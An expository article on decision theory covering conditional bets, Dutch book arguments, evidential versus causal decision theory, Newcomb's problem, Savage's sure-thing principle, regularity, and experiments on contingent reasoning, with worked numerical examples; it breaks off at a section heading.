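# Conditional bets and coherent choice when the outcome depends on the bettor's own decision

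## The question and the terms it needs

A conditional bet is a bet that is void, with the stake refunded, unless a named event, called the bet's condition, occurs. For example, someone pays 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if the horse Juniper wins the three o'clock race, and the bookmaker refunds the 0.40 if the race does not take place. Either Juniper wins, Juniper loses, or there is no race. If there is no race, the bettor ends up with the money she started with, whether or not she bought the ticket. So it seems that she can ignore that possibility and consider only how Juniper compares with the rest of the field.

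Now suppose the bettor is the steward who decides whether the race goes ahead. The ticket's terms are the same, but it is no longer clear that she can ignore the possibility of no race. She can void the bet herself. Letting the horses run may cost her something unrelated to the ticket, such as a repair bill for the track. If she allows racing only on firm ground, and Juniper runs best on firm ground, her decision to go ahead is a sign that Juniper will win. If she waters the track first, she changes Juniper's chances directly.

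The standard theory of conditional bets assumes that the bettor is a spectator who influences neither the condition nor the result. The steward's case raises the question of whether an agent may disregard some possibilities when it chooses, and whether the answer changes when its choice affects the payoffs or the condition.

### Acts, states and payoffs

Decision theory studies what an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. It describes a decision in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do, and a state is one of the ways the world might be, as listed in the description of the decision. An act and a state together determine an outcome. The payoff, or utility, of an outcome is what it is worth to the agent. Sums of money can stand in for utility if the agent cares only about money and values each extra unit equally. A credence is the agent's degree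 of belief in something, written as a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the spectator has credence 0.45 that Juniper wins, 0.45 that Juniper loses and 0.10 that there is no race. Her decision looks like this:

| | Juniper wins (0.45) | Juniper loses (0.45) | No race (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket at 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Do not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the credence in its state. Buying has an expected utility of 0.45 × 0.60 − 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.09, and not buying has an expected utility of 0. The last column adds the same amount to both sums, so removing it cannot change which act is better.

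The table is wrong for the steward because she herself brings about "no race". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who makes a mistake of this kind. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. But studying raises his chance of passing. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for a similar case. Passing is worth 1 to a student who studies and 5 to one who has had fun instead, and failing is worth −8 and −2 respectively. Not studying therefore dominates studying, meaning it has the higher payoff in every state. But the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not, so the expected payoff of studying is 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Comparing acts state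 by state is safe only if the states are independent of the acts, and much of what follows depends on what "independent" means.

### A sure loss and what it shows

A betting quotient is the price at which an agent would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if it wins. If the agent's credence in rain is 0.6, buying a rain ticket at 0.60 has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0, so the betting quotient is treated as a measure of the credence.

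Suppose an agent considers 0.60 a fair price for a ticket on rain tomorrow and also for a ticket on no rain. A bookmaker sells the agent both.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| No-rain ticket at 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Both together | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The agent pays 1.20, gets back exactly 1 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money in every state. The bookmaker can also guarantee the agent a loss if the quotients add up to less than 1. At 0.40 each, the bookmaker buys both tickets from the agent for 0.80 and collects 1.

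The example is a special case of a theorem. The probability axioms require that no quotient be negative, that a ticket certain to win have quotient 1, and that the quotients of two mutually exclusive events add up to the quotient for "one or the other". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, any set of quotients that breaks these axioms allows a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients yields a sure loss. Bruno de Finetti called an agent "coherent" if they are not open to a Dutch book.

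A weak Dutch book is a set of acceptable bets that loses in some state and gains in none. An agent who pays 1.00 for the rain ticket is open to one, since the agent breaks even if it rains and loses the 1.00 if it does not. "Coherent" without qualification means only that the agent is not open to the stronger kind of Dutch book, which loses in every state.

The missing 0.20 cannot be what is wrong with the rain bettor's quotients, because the agent can refuse to bet or may never meet a bookmaker. A stronger objection is that the same quotients also expose the agent to a sure gain. A bookmaker who buys both tickets from the agent at 0.60 each pays 1.20 and collects only 1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". If exposure to a sure loss were a reason to change one's quotients, exposure to a sure gain would seem to be a reason to keep them.

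Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in 1926, had a different fault in mind. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, develops this idea and reads the Dutch book as a dramatization of a fault already present. He calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving two different evaluations to the same thing at the same time. The rain bettor does this. Buying a no-rain ticket for 0.60 means gaining 0.40 if it stays dry and losing 0.60 if it rains. Selling a rain ticket for 0.40 has the same result. So a bettor who will pay 0.60 for the no-rain ticket in effect values the rain ticket at 0.40, while also valuing it at 0.60 when it is offered directly. The bookmaker profits by selling the bettor the rain ticket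 at 0.60 and, in effect, buying it back at 0.40.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, places the fault in the agent's beliefs rather than in its evaluations. He argues that a being with beliefs but no preferences would still be making a mistake if it thought P more likely than "P or Q". On his account, a credence sanctions certain bets as fair, other things being equal, and a set of credences that sanctions bets that together guarantee a loss is defective as a set of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that credences sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so the argument can fault only the combination. This more modest conclusion is enough for assessing an agent's choices, because it still implies that the agent's evaluations of its options conflict, which is a defect whether or not anyone exploits it.

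Even the modest conclusion depends on the assumption that bets acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. Someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but reasonably refuse to take both. To avoid such cases, writers on the subject usually keep the stakes small or state payoffs in utility. The assumption is mild for the two rain tickets, but more questionable when accepting one bet changes what the agent will later do about another.

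### What the bookmaker may know

Losing money on a bet doesn't show that the bettor is incoherent. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes Betty, who knows that someone has tossed a fair coin but has not seen how it fell. She pays 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. A bookmaker who has seen the coin could make a policy of offering her this ticket only when the coin shows tails, and would then never lose. Betty has done nothing wrong, because the bookmaker profits from information about the coin, while her coherence depends only on her attitudes.

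The bookmaker may therefore know nothing that the agent does not. In Armendt's version, the bookmaker knows the odds at which the agent will bet but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. For bets made at different times, Mahtani adds that the bookmaker may learn the agent's credences only as the agent comes to have them. For example, an agent's credence that a cricket match will be cancelled might rise from 0.50 to 0.75 as clouds gather during the morning. A bookmaker who foresaw this change could buy a ticket that pays 1 if the match is cancelled from the agent for 0.50 and later sell it back for 0.75. This would guarantee the bookmaker a profit of 0.25, even though the agent had only responded to the evidence.

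The rule is harder to apply when a bet concerns the agent itself. In Mahtani's example, Charlotte's credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75, but she is only 80% sure that this is her credence. A bookmaker who knows all her credences pays her 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if her credence about London is 0.75. She thinks the price is fair, but she is certain to lose 0.20. Yet it hardly seems incoherent to be unsure of one's exact credences. Mahtani concludes that the usual picture, in which the bookmaker sees all the agent's credences and nothing else, is too generous. She proposes that a loss should count as proof of incoherence only if the agent would still lose however the non-logical words in the bets were reinterpreted.

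A simpler way to handle Charlotte's case is to apply the rule literally. The bookmaker knows what her credence is and she does not, which breaks the rule even though the information is about Charlotte herself. The steward at the racecourse needs the same protection. While she is still deciding whether to call off the race, a bookmaker who can tell from her character that she will do so has inside information about the condition of her bet.

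Some philosophers doubt that the rule is essential. An agent may have inconsistent attitudes because it has missed some complicated truth of logic, and a bookmaker would then need better logic than the agent's to exploit them. The attitudes are still inconsistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. The rule is therefore best taken as a condition on when a loss counts as evidence that an agent is inconsistent. If the bookmaker had more information than the agent, the loss may be due to that advantage, and it does not by itself show inconsistency.

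### Signs and causes

An act can be evidence for a state without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss is more likely, because the result suggests that the coin favours heads, but the first toss does not affect the second. Similarly, if the steward's years of experience incline her to let races go ahead when the ground is firm, then finding herself about to say yes is evidence that the ground is firm, even though saying yes does not make it firm.

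Two rules of choice differ in how much weight they give such evidence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs each outcome by its conditional probability, given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) weighs each outcome by how likely the act is to bring it about. In Schwarz's terms, both require the states in the table to be independent of the acts. Independence in EDT means that learning of the act would not change the credence in the state, while in CDT it means that the act has no influence on the state.

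The two rules give conflicting answers in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds £1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The night before, a highly reliable predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this and cannot now change what is in the opaque box.

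| | £1,000,000 in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Schwarz works the evidential calculation for an agent who is 95% confident that the forecast is right, whichever way it chooses. EDT weighs each payoff by the credence of the state given the act:

- Opaque box alone: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000.
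- Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000.

So an EDT agent takes one box, which has a much higher expected payoff by EDT's calculation. The predictor can be barely better than chance, since with these sums EDT favours one box whenever the agent's confidence in the forecast exceeds 50.05%.

For CDT the money is either there or not, and the agent has some credence p that it is there, which is the same for both acts:

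- Opaque box alone: p × 1,000,000.
- Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by £1,000 for every value of p. This is the same dominance reasoning that misled the student, but here the agent cannot influence the states.

Writers on CDT make "bring about" precise in several ways. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) weight each possible outcome of an act by the probability that it would occur if the agent performed the act. David Lewis instead uses complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts as his states, and weights each by the agent's unconditional credence in it. The versions agree in ordinary cases, including Newcomb's problem.

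People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so nearly always leave with £1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with £1,000. Causal theorists reply that the predictor gave the first group better options, and that everyone in that group could have had £1,000 more by taking both boxes. Schwarz adds that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whatever the box contained. It seems odd to act against advice that one already knows a better-informed friend would give. Some causal theorists grant that the best plan for an agent who expects to meet the predictor is to become the sort of person who takes one box, but they hold that the best choice when the moment comes is still to take both.

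The disagreement also arises without a far-fetched predictor. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that one gene causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer −10, and the agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it does not. EDT gives smoking −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and abstaining −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2, so according to EDT the agent should abstain. But abstaining does not remove the gene, and the agent is better off by 1 if it smokes, whether or not it has the gene. Many people find this a harder case for EDT than the case with the boxes. An advantage of EDT is that it uses only credences and utilities, so it needs no account of causation, a notion some philosophers would prefer to do without.

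The dispute is still open after more than fifty years. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. When an agent's own decision is a sign of how a ticket will pay, two agents with the same credences can therefore disagree about which tickets are worth buying.

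## Deciding which states can be left out

The spectator at the racecourse could drop the "no race" column from her table because it added the same amount to both sums. This works for any two acts and any list of states, as long as the choice of act doesn't change the probabilities of the states.

Write P(s) for the agent's credence in a state s, and u(a, s) for what act a pays in that state. The expected utility of a, written EU(a), is the sum over all states of P(s) × u(a, s), and EU(b) is the same sum with b's payoffs. Each state has the same P(s) in both sums, so the difference between them is

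EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)],

where Σ stands for adding up over the states. If both acts pay the same in some state, the bracket for that state is zero, and the state drops out however probable it is. Only the states in which the choice affects the payoff remain.

Suppose a fair coin decides between two states, H and T:

| | H (0.5) | T (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Act a | 10 | 7 |
| Act b | 4 | 7 |

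The expected utilities are 8.5 for a and 5.5 for b. The difference of 3 comes entirely from H: 0.5 × (10 − 4). If the utility in T were 7,000 under both acts, or −7,000, a would still be better by 3. The agent still needs the utility in T to work out the expected utility of either act, and the probability of T to work out how much better a is. An agent that drops T and treats H as certain will put a ahead by 6 instead of 3. It ranks the acts correctly, but if it had to pay a fee for a whichever way the coin fell, it would pay up to twice what the advantage is worth.

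Leaving out H is worse, because an agent that considers only T sees a payoff of 7 from both acts, is indifferent, and may take b, although a pays more in H. Which states are safe to leave out also depends on which acts the agent is comparing. Adding an act that pays 4 in H and 20 in T would make T matter again. So no set of states is safe to leave out of every decision unless the agent gives it probability zero.

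### Savage's sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in the opposite direction. In 1954 he took a version of this rule as a basic requirement on preferences, and from it and several other postulates he derived that a rational agent has probabilities and maximises expected utility. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) retells the story Savage used to introduce the rule. A businessman is thinking of buying some property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win. In general, if a person prefers f to g knowing that B has occurred, and also knowing that B has not occurred, then he should prefer f to g when he knows nothing about B.

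Savage thought this wording too loose for an axiom because it relies on an undefined notion of knowing. He replaced it with a postulate called P2. As Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) state it in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, P2 applies to two acts that differ if E occurs and agree if it does not. It requires that the preference between them stay the same whatever payoff they share outside E. In the coin example, replacing both 7s with 7,000s must not affect the choice between a and b. Liu (2017) shows in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* that the postulate is strictly stronger than the informal principle Savage meant it to capture.

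Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* gives the most useful version for conditional bets. Someone offers an agent a bet that the world will end tonight. If it does end, no money will change hands, so taking the bet is as good as refusing it. The agent may therefore compare the two options only on the supposition that the world does not end. Gallow adds the condition that taking the bet must not influence whether the world ends.

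Some people's preferences violate the principle even when that condition holds. The chapter *Risk* in Schwarz's textbook gives a version of a problem by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws a ball from an urn with 80 red balls, 19 green ones and 1 blue one. The agent chooses between A and B, and separately between C and D.

| | Red (0.80) | Green (0.19) | Blue (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
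| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

A and B pay the same on red, and so do C and D. Without the red column, A is identical to C, and B to D. So anyone who ignores red and prefers B to A must also prefer D to C. Yet many people choose B and C. They like the extra £200 when they will probably get nothing anyway, but they will not risk a certain £1,000 for it. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both choices maximise expected utility.

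Schwarz does not think these people are irrational. Getting nothing after turning down a certain £1,000 may be worse than getting nothing when no safe option existed, and if the agent cares about that difference, the description of the outcome should include it. But then the payoffs in the red column are no longer equal in the choice between C and D, because D gives £1,000 to someone who gambled and C gives £1,000 to someone who played safe. The rule still holds, but to apply it the agent has to check that the two outcomes are equal in everything they care about, not only in money.

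Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss a similar case from the economist Peter Diamond. A decision maker can give a single good to either of two equally deserving people, Robbie and Bobbie, or toss a coin to decide between them. One deserving person gets the good however the coin lands, so neither state seems to give a reason to prefer any of the options. Yet many people prefer the toss because it gives both a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson defend that preference, and leave open whether it refutes the principle or shows that chances belong in the outcomes. Neither case causes trouble for a bettor who cares only about money and values each unit equally, but the assumption that the agent does not influence the states still can.

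### When the act moves the probabilities

We can use simpler numbers for the student who thought that studying was wasted effort. Passing adds 10 to his payoff. Studying reduces his payoff by 1 and raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8.

| | Pass | Fail | Chance of passing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | −1 | 0.8 | 7 |
| Do not study | 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |

In each state, not studying is better by 1. In expectation, studying is better by 4. The derivation above no longer applies, because it relied on each state having the same probability under both acts. If P(s | a) is the probability of s when the agent does a, the difference between the acts has two parts:

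EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(s | a) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] + Σ [P(s | a) − P(s | b)] × u(b, s).

The sum on the left compares payoffs within each state, and for the student it is −1. The sum on the right measures what the agent gains by shifting probability from one state to another. Studying shifts 0.5 of probability from a state worth 0 to a state worth 10, which adds 5, for a total of 4. When the probabilities do not change, the sum on the right is zero, leaving the earlier formula.

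A state with equal payoffs drops out of the sum on the left but not the one on the right. Suppose a pays 10 in H and b pays 4, both pay 0 in T, and the probability of H is 0.2 if the agent does a and 0.8 if it does b. Then a has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and b has 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, although a would clearly be better if T were left out. In the steward's case, T would be the state in which she calls off the race and the ticket is void, and she can't disregard it just because the payoffs there are equal.

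Some comparisons hold even if the agent's choice affects the probabilities of the states. In the first coin example, a never pays less than 7 and b never pays more than 7, so no change in the probabilities could make b better. Gallow calls an option uniformly dominated if some number is above all of its payoffs and below all of a rival's. Even an agent that follows EDT will reject such an option. So an agent that is unsure whether it influences the states can check whether the worst payoff of one act is at least as good as the best payoff of the other. If it is, the agent can choose the first act without settling whether it influences the states.

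It usually matters whether the probabilities of the states depend on the bettor's choice. *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Blackwell, 2023) discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce. A man in a rough neighbourhood offers to "protect" a parked car for $10, and a new windshield costs $400. Whether or not the windshield is broken, the driver has $10 more if he refuses. But if the chance of a broken windshield is 0.1 after paying and 0.9 after refusing, paying has an expected value of −$50 and refusing −$360. Evidential and causal decision theory both favour paying here, because paying is both a sign that the windshield will stay intact and a cause of its staying intact.

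Savage's own example fails in the same way with a small change. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed EDT, made the election one for mayor and supposed that buying the property would help the Democrat win (Jeffrey 1983, *The Sure Thing Principle*). Pearl adds that the businessman thinks this candidate would be a disaster for the city. Buying is a good deal once the result is in, whoever has won, but it may be a terrible one before the election. Savage tacitly assumed that a single property deal could not swing a presidential election, and Pearl says we don't know whether Savage noticed that his principle depended on this.

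Jeffrey's remedy was to restrict the principle to cases in which "states are independent of acts". Pearl objects that this excludes too much. In many medical studies people choose their own treatment, so treatment goes together with traits such as sex or education that it cannot affect. Pearl wants to exclude only causal dependence. His condition is

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)),

where do(f) means that someone brings f about, as opposed to merely observing that f has happened. If B is equally probable whichever act the agent performs in this sense, and the agent prefers f to g given B and also given not-B, then it should prefer f. The proof is short. Expected utility is an average of the utilities in the two cases, and the condition makes the weights the same for both acts.

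The two conditions differ in the example where a pays 10 in H, b pays 4 in H, and both pay 0 in T. If choosing b instead of a causes the probability of H to rise from 0.2 to 0.8, both conditions fail and both rules favour b. If the act is only a sign of H, as a choice is only a sign of the prediction in Newcomb's problem, the rules disagree. An EDT agent still compares 2 with 3.2 and takes b. A CDT agent gives H the same probability p under both acts, so it leaves out T, compares 10p with 4p, and takes a. Pearl's claim that Jeffrey's restriction is "obviously an overkill" is persuasive only to someone who already agrees that signs should not count. An evidential theorist who takes one box in Newcomb's problem needs a restriction as wide as Jeffrey's.

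In 1972 the statistician Colin Blyth devised a game in which the failure is harder to see. Suppose a hospital has records on 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, with these rates of recovery:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.7 (80 patients) | 0.2 (20 patients) | 0.6 |
| Untreated | 0.8 (20 patients) | 0.3 (80 patients) | 0.4 |

A bettor chooses one of the two groups, draws a patient from it at random, and wins 1 if that patient recovered. She would choose the untreated group if she knew that the case would be mild, and also if she knew that it would be severe. Without knowing, she should choose the treated group, which wins with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the untreated group. "Mild" and "severe" describe the patient she draws, and choosing the treated group raises the probability of a mild case from 0.2 to 0.8, even though she can't change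 how ill anyone is. According to Pearl, Blyth recalled that the game worried Savage at first, and that Savage later denied it was a counterexample. Pearl thinks the game does refute the original wording, though not the causal version.

The causal version has its own drawback, which Gallow illustrates with a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, and the traveller knows from history books that the library burned. If he stops the general on the left, it follows that the one on the right had the orders, and vice versa. A CDT agent that expects to stop the right-hand general should therefore stop the left-hand one, but once it expects to do that, it should switch back. Gallow calls a decision theory stable if its verdicts depend only on the payoffs and on the probability of each state given each act, so that they do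 not change as the agent makes up its mind. EDT is stable, and so are several revised versions of CDT.

Gallow proves that no stable theory can satisfy the causal sure-thing principle, given two modest assumptions: an option uniformly worse than every alternative is irrational, and a risk-neutral agent must treat an expected amount like the same amount for certain. If we slightly strengthen the first assumption, so that the agent may remove uniformly worse options from the menu, the same result holds for a weaker principle that covers only states in which both acts have exactly the same outcome. A bettor uses this weaker principle when she disregards the possibility that her bet is void. So if she wants to disregard every such possibility that she cannot causally influence, she has to accept a theory whose advice can change while she deliberates.

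### Ignoring the same states for every purpose

An agent might instead leave a fixed set of states out of account in everything it does, including choosing, buying and selling. It then behaves exactly as if those states had probability zero. Suppose it ignores H and owns a ticket that pays 10 in H and nothing in T. The ticket is worth nothing to the agent, so it is willing to give the ticket away:

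| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| Give the ticket away | −10 | 0 |

This is a weak Dutch book, but Lehman and Kemeny's theorem implies that nobody can turn it into a sure loss, because probabilities of 0 for H and 1 for T obey the probability axioms. An agent that ignored H when choosing but counted it when trading tickets could be open to a sure loss.

Savage's postulates permit this agent too. He calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only when the event occurs. In Baccelli and Hartmann's account of the theory, if one act is at least as good as another everywhere and better on some event, the agent must strictly prefer it only if that event is not null. The agent's own preferences determine which events are null, so an agent that treats H as null and picks b over a in the first coin example breaks no postulate.

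Philosophers who find this too permissive require strict coherence, which means that the agent should not be open even to a weak Dutch book. With finitely many states, this is equivalent to regularity, the requirement that the agent's credence in every possible state be above zero. If some possible state has probability zero, the agent will give away a ticket on it, as above. Conversely, if every state has a positive probability, the bets in a weak Dutch book have a negative total expected value. At least one of them must then have a negative expected value by itself, and the agent will refuse it.

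In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek lists more than a dozen defenders of some version of regularity, from John Kemeny and Abner Shimony in 1955 to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms in 1980 and others since, though he rejects it himself. Part of regularity's appeal is that keeping the ticket costs nothing and might bring in 10. Regularity also matters for learning, because the usual formula for the probability of H given evidence X is P(H and X) / P(X). If P(H) starts at zero, the numerator is always zero, so no evidence to which the agent gives a positive probability can ever raise it. If the evidence is H itself, the denominator is also zero and the formula is undefined, which leaves an agent that ignored H without guidance when it learns that H is true.

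Regularity is harder to defend when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a pointer could stop at any point on a circle, with no point more likely than another. If each point had a probability of 0.001, any thousand points would already use up the total probability of 1, and the same problem arises for any smaller positive number. Each point must therefore have probability zero, even though the pointer will stop at one of them. Baccelli and Hartmann note that every individual state is null in Savage's theorem. Some defenders of regularity respond by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

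Hájek raises the further difficulty that a possible event may have no probability at all for the agent. Some philosophers think this must be true of an agent's own options while it is deliberating. Hájek argues against them, but if they are right, "I will let the race go ahead" has no positive probability for the deliberating steward, although it is plainly possible.

Regularity is also not the only way to stop an agent from giving tickets away. Blackwell uses a framework that describes an agent by the gambles it prefers to no gamble, and coherence requires the agent to want every gamble that might win and cannot lose. An agent with zero credence in H can meet this requirement by maximising expected utility and breaking ties in favour of the weakly dominant act. It will not give away its ticket on H, but it will sell the ticket for 0.01 because it is certain of gaining by the sale. A regular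 agent whose credence in H is one in ten thousand will also sell at that price, because it values the ticket at 0.001.

The weak test by itself therefore offers little protection against neglecting a state, since it rules out a price of exactly zero but allows any positive price, however small. The fault it finds also differs from the one Armendt had in mind, which was putting two values on the same thing. The agent that gives its ticket away values the ticket at zero in every form. If the agent has good reason to think that H cannot happen, giving the ticket away is harmless. If it thinks H could well happen and ignores it anyway, it is acting against its own beliefs and exposing itself to a real loss in H. A weak Dutch book is best treated as a reason to ask which of these is the case, though game theorists give more weight to a loss in a single outcome when they test several players at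 once.

### Missing the states that matter

People often make the opposite mistake of failing to concentrate on the states in which their choice makes a difference. For example, suppose a bidder in a sealed-bid auction values the item at 10 and is thinking of bidding 12. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the highest rival bid is below 10, she wins at the same price either way, and if it is above 12, she loses either way. Her choice between 10 and 12 matters only if the highest rival bid lies in between, and then bidding 12 makes her pay more than the item is worth to her. Bidding above one's value can only hurt, yet bidders in laboratory auctions often do it.

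In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) ran laboratory experiments on problems in which a subject's decision affects the payoff in some states but not in others. These included auctions and the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones. Subjects faced each problem in its standard form and in a form that directed their attention to the states in which the decision mattered. An agent that obeys the sure-thing principle would choose the same way in both, but many subjects did not. Esponda and Vespa attribute a large part of the familiar anomalies to this discrepancy. Telling subjects which states matter did not eliminate it. Subjects seem to have trouble imagining themselves in a situation that has not yet happened, even when they know that their choice matters only in that situation.

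Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, tried to find out how much of the difficulty comes from uncertainty itself. Their subjects offered a price for a firm without knowing whether its value was low or high. In the usual form of this problem, the seller accepts any price that is at least the firm's value, and the firm is worth 50% more to the buyer. Suppose the value is equally likely to be 20 or 120. An offer of 20 buys the firm only if its value is low, for a gain of 30 − 20 = 10, so the expected gain is 5. An offer of 120 buys the firm in both cases. It loses 90 if the value is low and gains 60 if it is high, for an expected loss of 15.

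A buyer who offers an amount in between, such as 50, has clearly failed to leave out the high-value state. If the value is high, the seller refuses both 50 and 20, so this state gives the buyer no reason to prefer either offer. If the value is low, the seller accepts both, and the buyer who offered 50 has paid 30 too much.

In the comparison treatment there was no uncertainty. One firm had the low value and another had the high value, and the subject named a single price that went to both. As an earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic States versus Multiple Certainties*, points out, the calculations are identical for anyone who is neutral about risk. The online appendices by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues list the prices that subjects submitted, from which these percentages come (the second row adds up several smaller categories):

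| Price submitted, all rounds | One firm of uncertain value | Two firms of known value |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the low value | 42.7% | 53.9% |
| Between the low and the high value | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Exactly the high value | 21.3% | 17.2% |

Removing the uncertainty raised the share of subjects' offers at the low value by about 11 percentage points and reduced the offers in between by about a third. Practice had much less effect. In the last ten rounds, the share at the low value was 43.0% with uncertainty and 55.5% without it, close to the figures for all rounds. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues conclude that uncertainty accounts for a substantial part of the difficulty. It cannot account for all of it, since 46% of offers missed the low value even when subjects knew what both firms were worth. Many of those misses may be due to having to consider two cases at once, or to the arithmetic.

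## Pricing a bet that is void unless an event occurs

The buyers in the firm experiments had to work out for themselves when their offer made a difference. In a conditional bet the terms settle this in advance. Let A be the event the bettor backs, such as Juniper winning, and E the condition, such as the race taking place. A conditional ticket on A given E, bought at price q, has three possible results:

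| | A and E | E without A | No E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer receives | 1 | 0 | q (refund) |
| Net result | 1 − q | −q | 0 |

Textbooks usually define the probability of A given E as the ratio P(A and E) / P(E). In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti instead defined it as the price at which an agent would buy or sell the conditional ticket, and derived the ratio from the requirement that the agent be coherent.

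### Building the ticket from ordinary ones

The derivation uses ordinary tickets, which carry no refund. Suppose an agent buys one ticket on "A and E" and sells q tickets on E. Leaving aside what the tickets cost, the results are:

| | A and E | E without A | No E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one ticket on "A and E" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell q tickets on E | −q | −q | 0 |
| Both together | 1 − q | −q | 0 |

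The bottom row is the net result of the conditional ticket. If the agent's credences are its prices for ordinary tickets, the pair costs P(A and E) − q × P(E). The net result of the conditional ticket already includes its price, so there is nothing more to pay for it. Two arrangements with the same results in every state should cost the same, so the pair should cost nothing either:

P(A and E) − q × P(E) = 0, and therefore q = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above zero.

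For the spectator at the racecourse, the fair price is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50. At 0.40 she saves 0.10 on a ticket that has a 90% chance of counting, so buying is better than not buying by 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, as in her table.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an equivalent construction in which the refund is a separate ticket. The agent buys one ticket that pays 1 if A and E both happen, and another that pays q, the price of the conditional ticket, if E does not happen. Suppose P(E) = 0.5 and P(A and E) = 0.3, so the fair price q is 0.60. The first ticket costs 0.30. The second pays 0.60 with probability 0.5, so it also costs 0.30. Together they cost 0.60, the same as the conditional ticket.

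Now suppose that an agent with these credences pays 0.70 for the conditional ticket. A bookmaker also buys a ticket on "A and E" from the agent for 0.30, and sells it 0.7 of a ticket on E for 0.35. The agent considers both of these prices fair. Its net results are:

| | A given E, bought at 0.70 | "A and E", sold at 0.30 | 0.7 of E, bought at 0.35 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | +0.30 | −0.70 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
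| E without A | −0.70 | +0.30 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| No E | 0 | +0.30 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

The agent loses 0.05 in every state. As with the rain tickets, it has put two values on the same thing. It pays 0.70 for a ticket that it values at 0.60 when someone offers the ticket in parts. If the agent's price were too low, the bookmaker would reverse all three trades. In general, the sure loss is the error in the price multiplied by P(E), which here is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05.

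### Ignoring a state without doubting it

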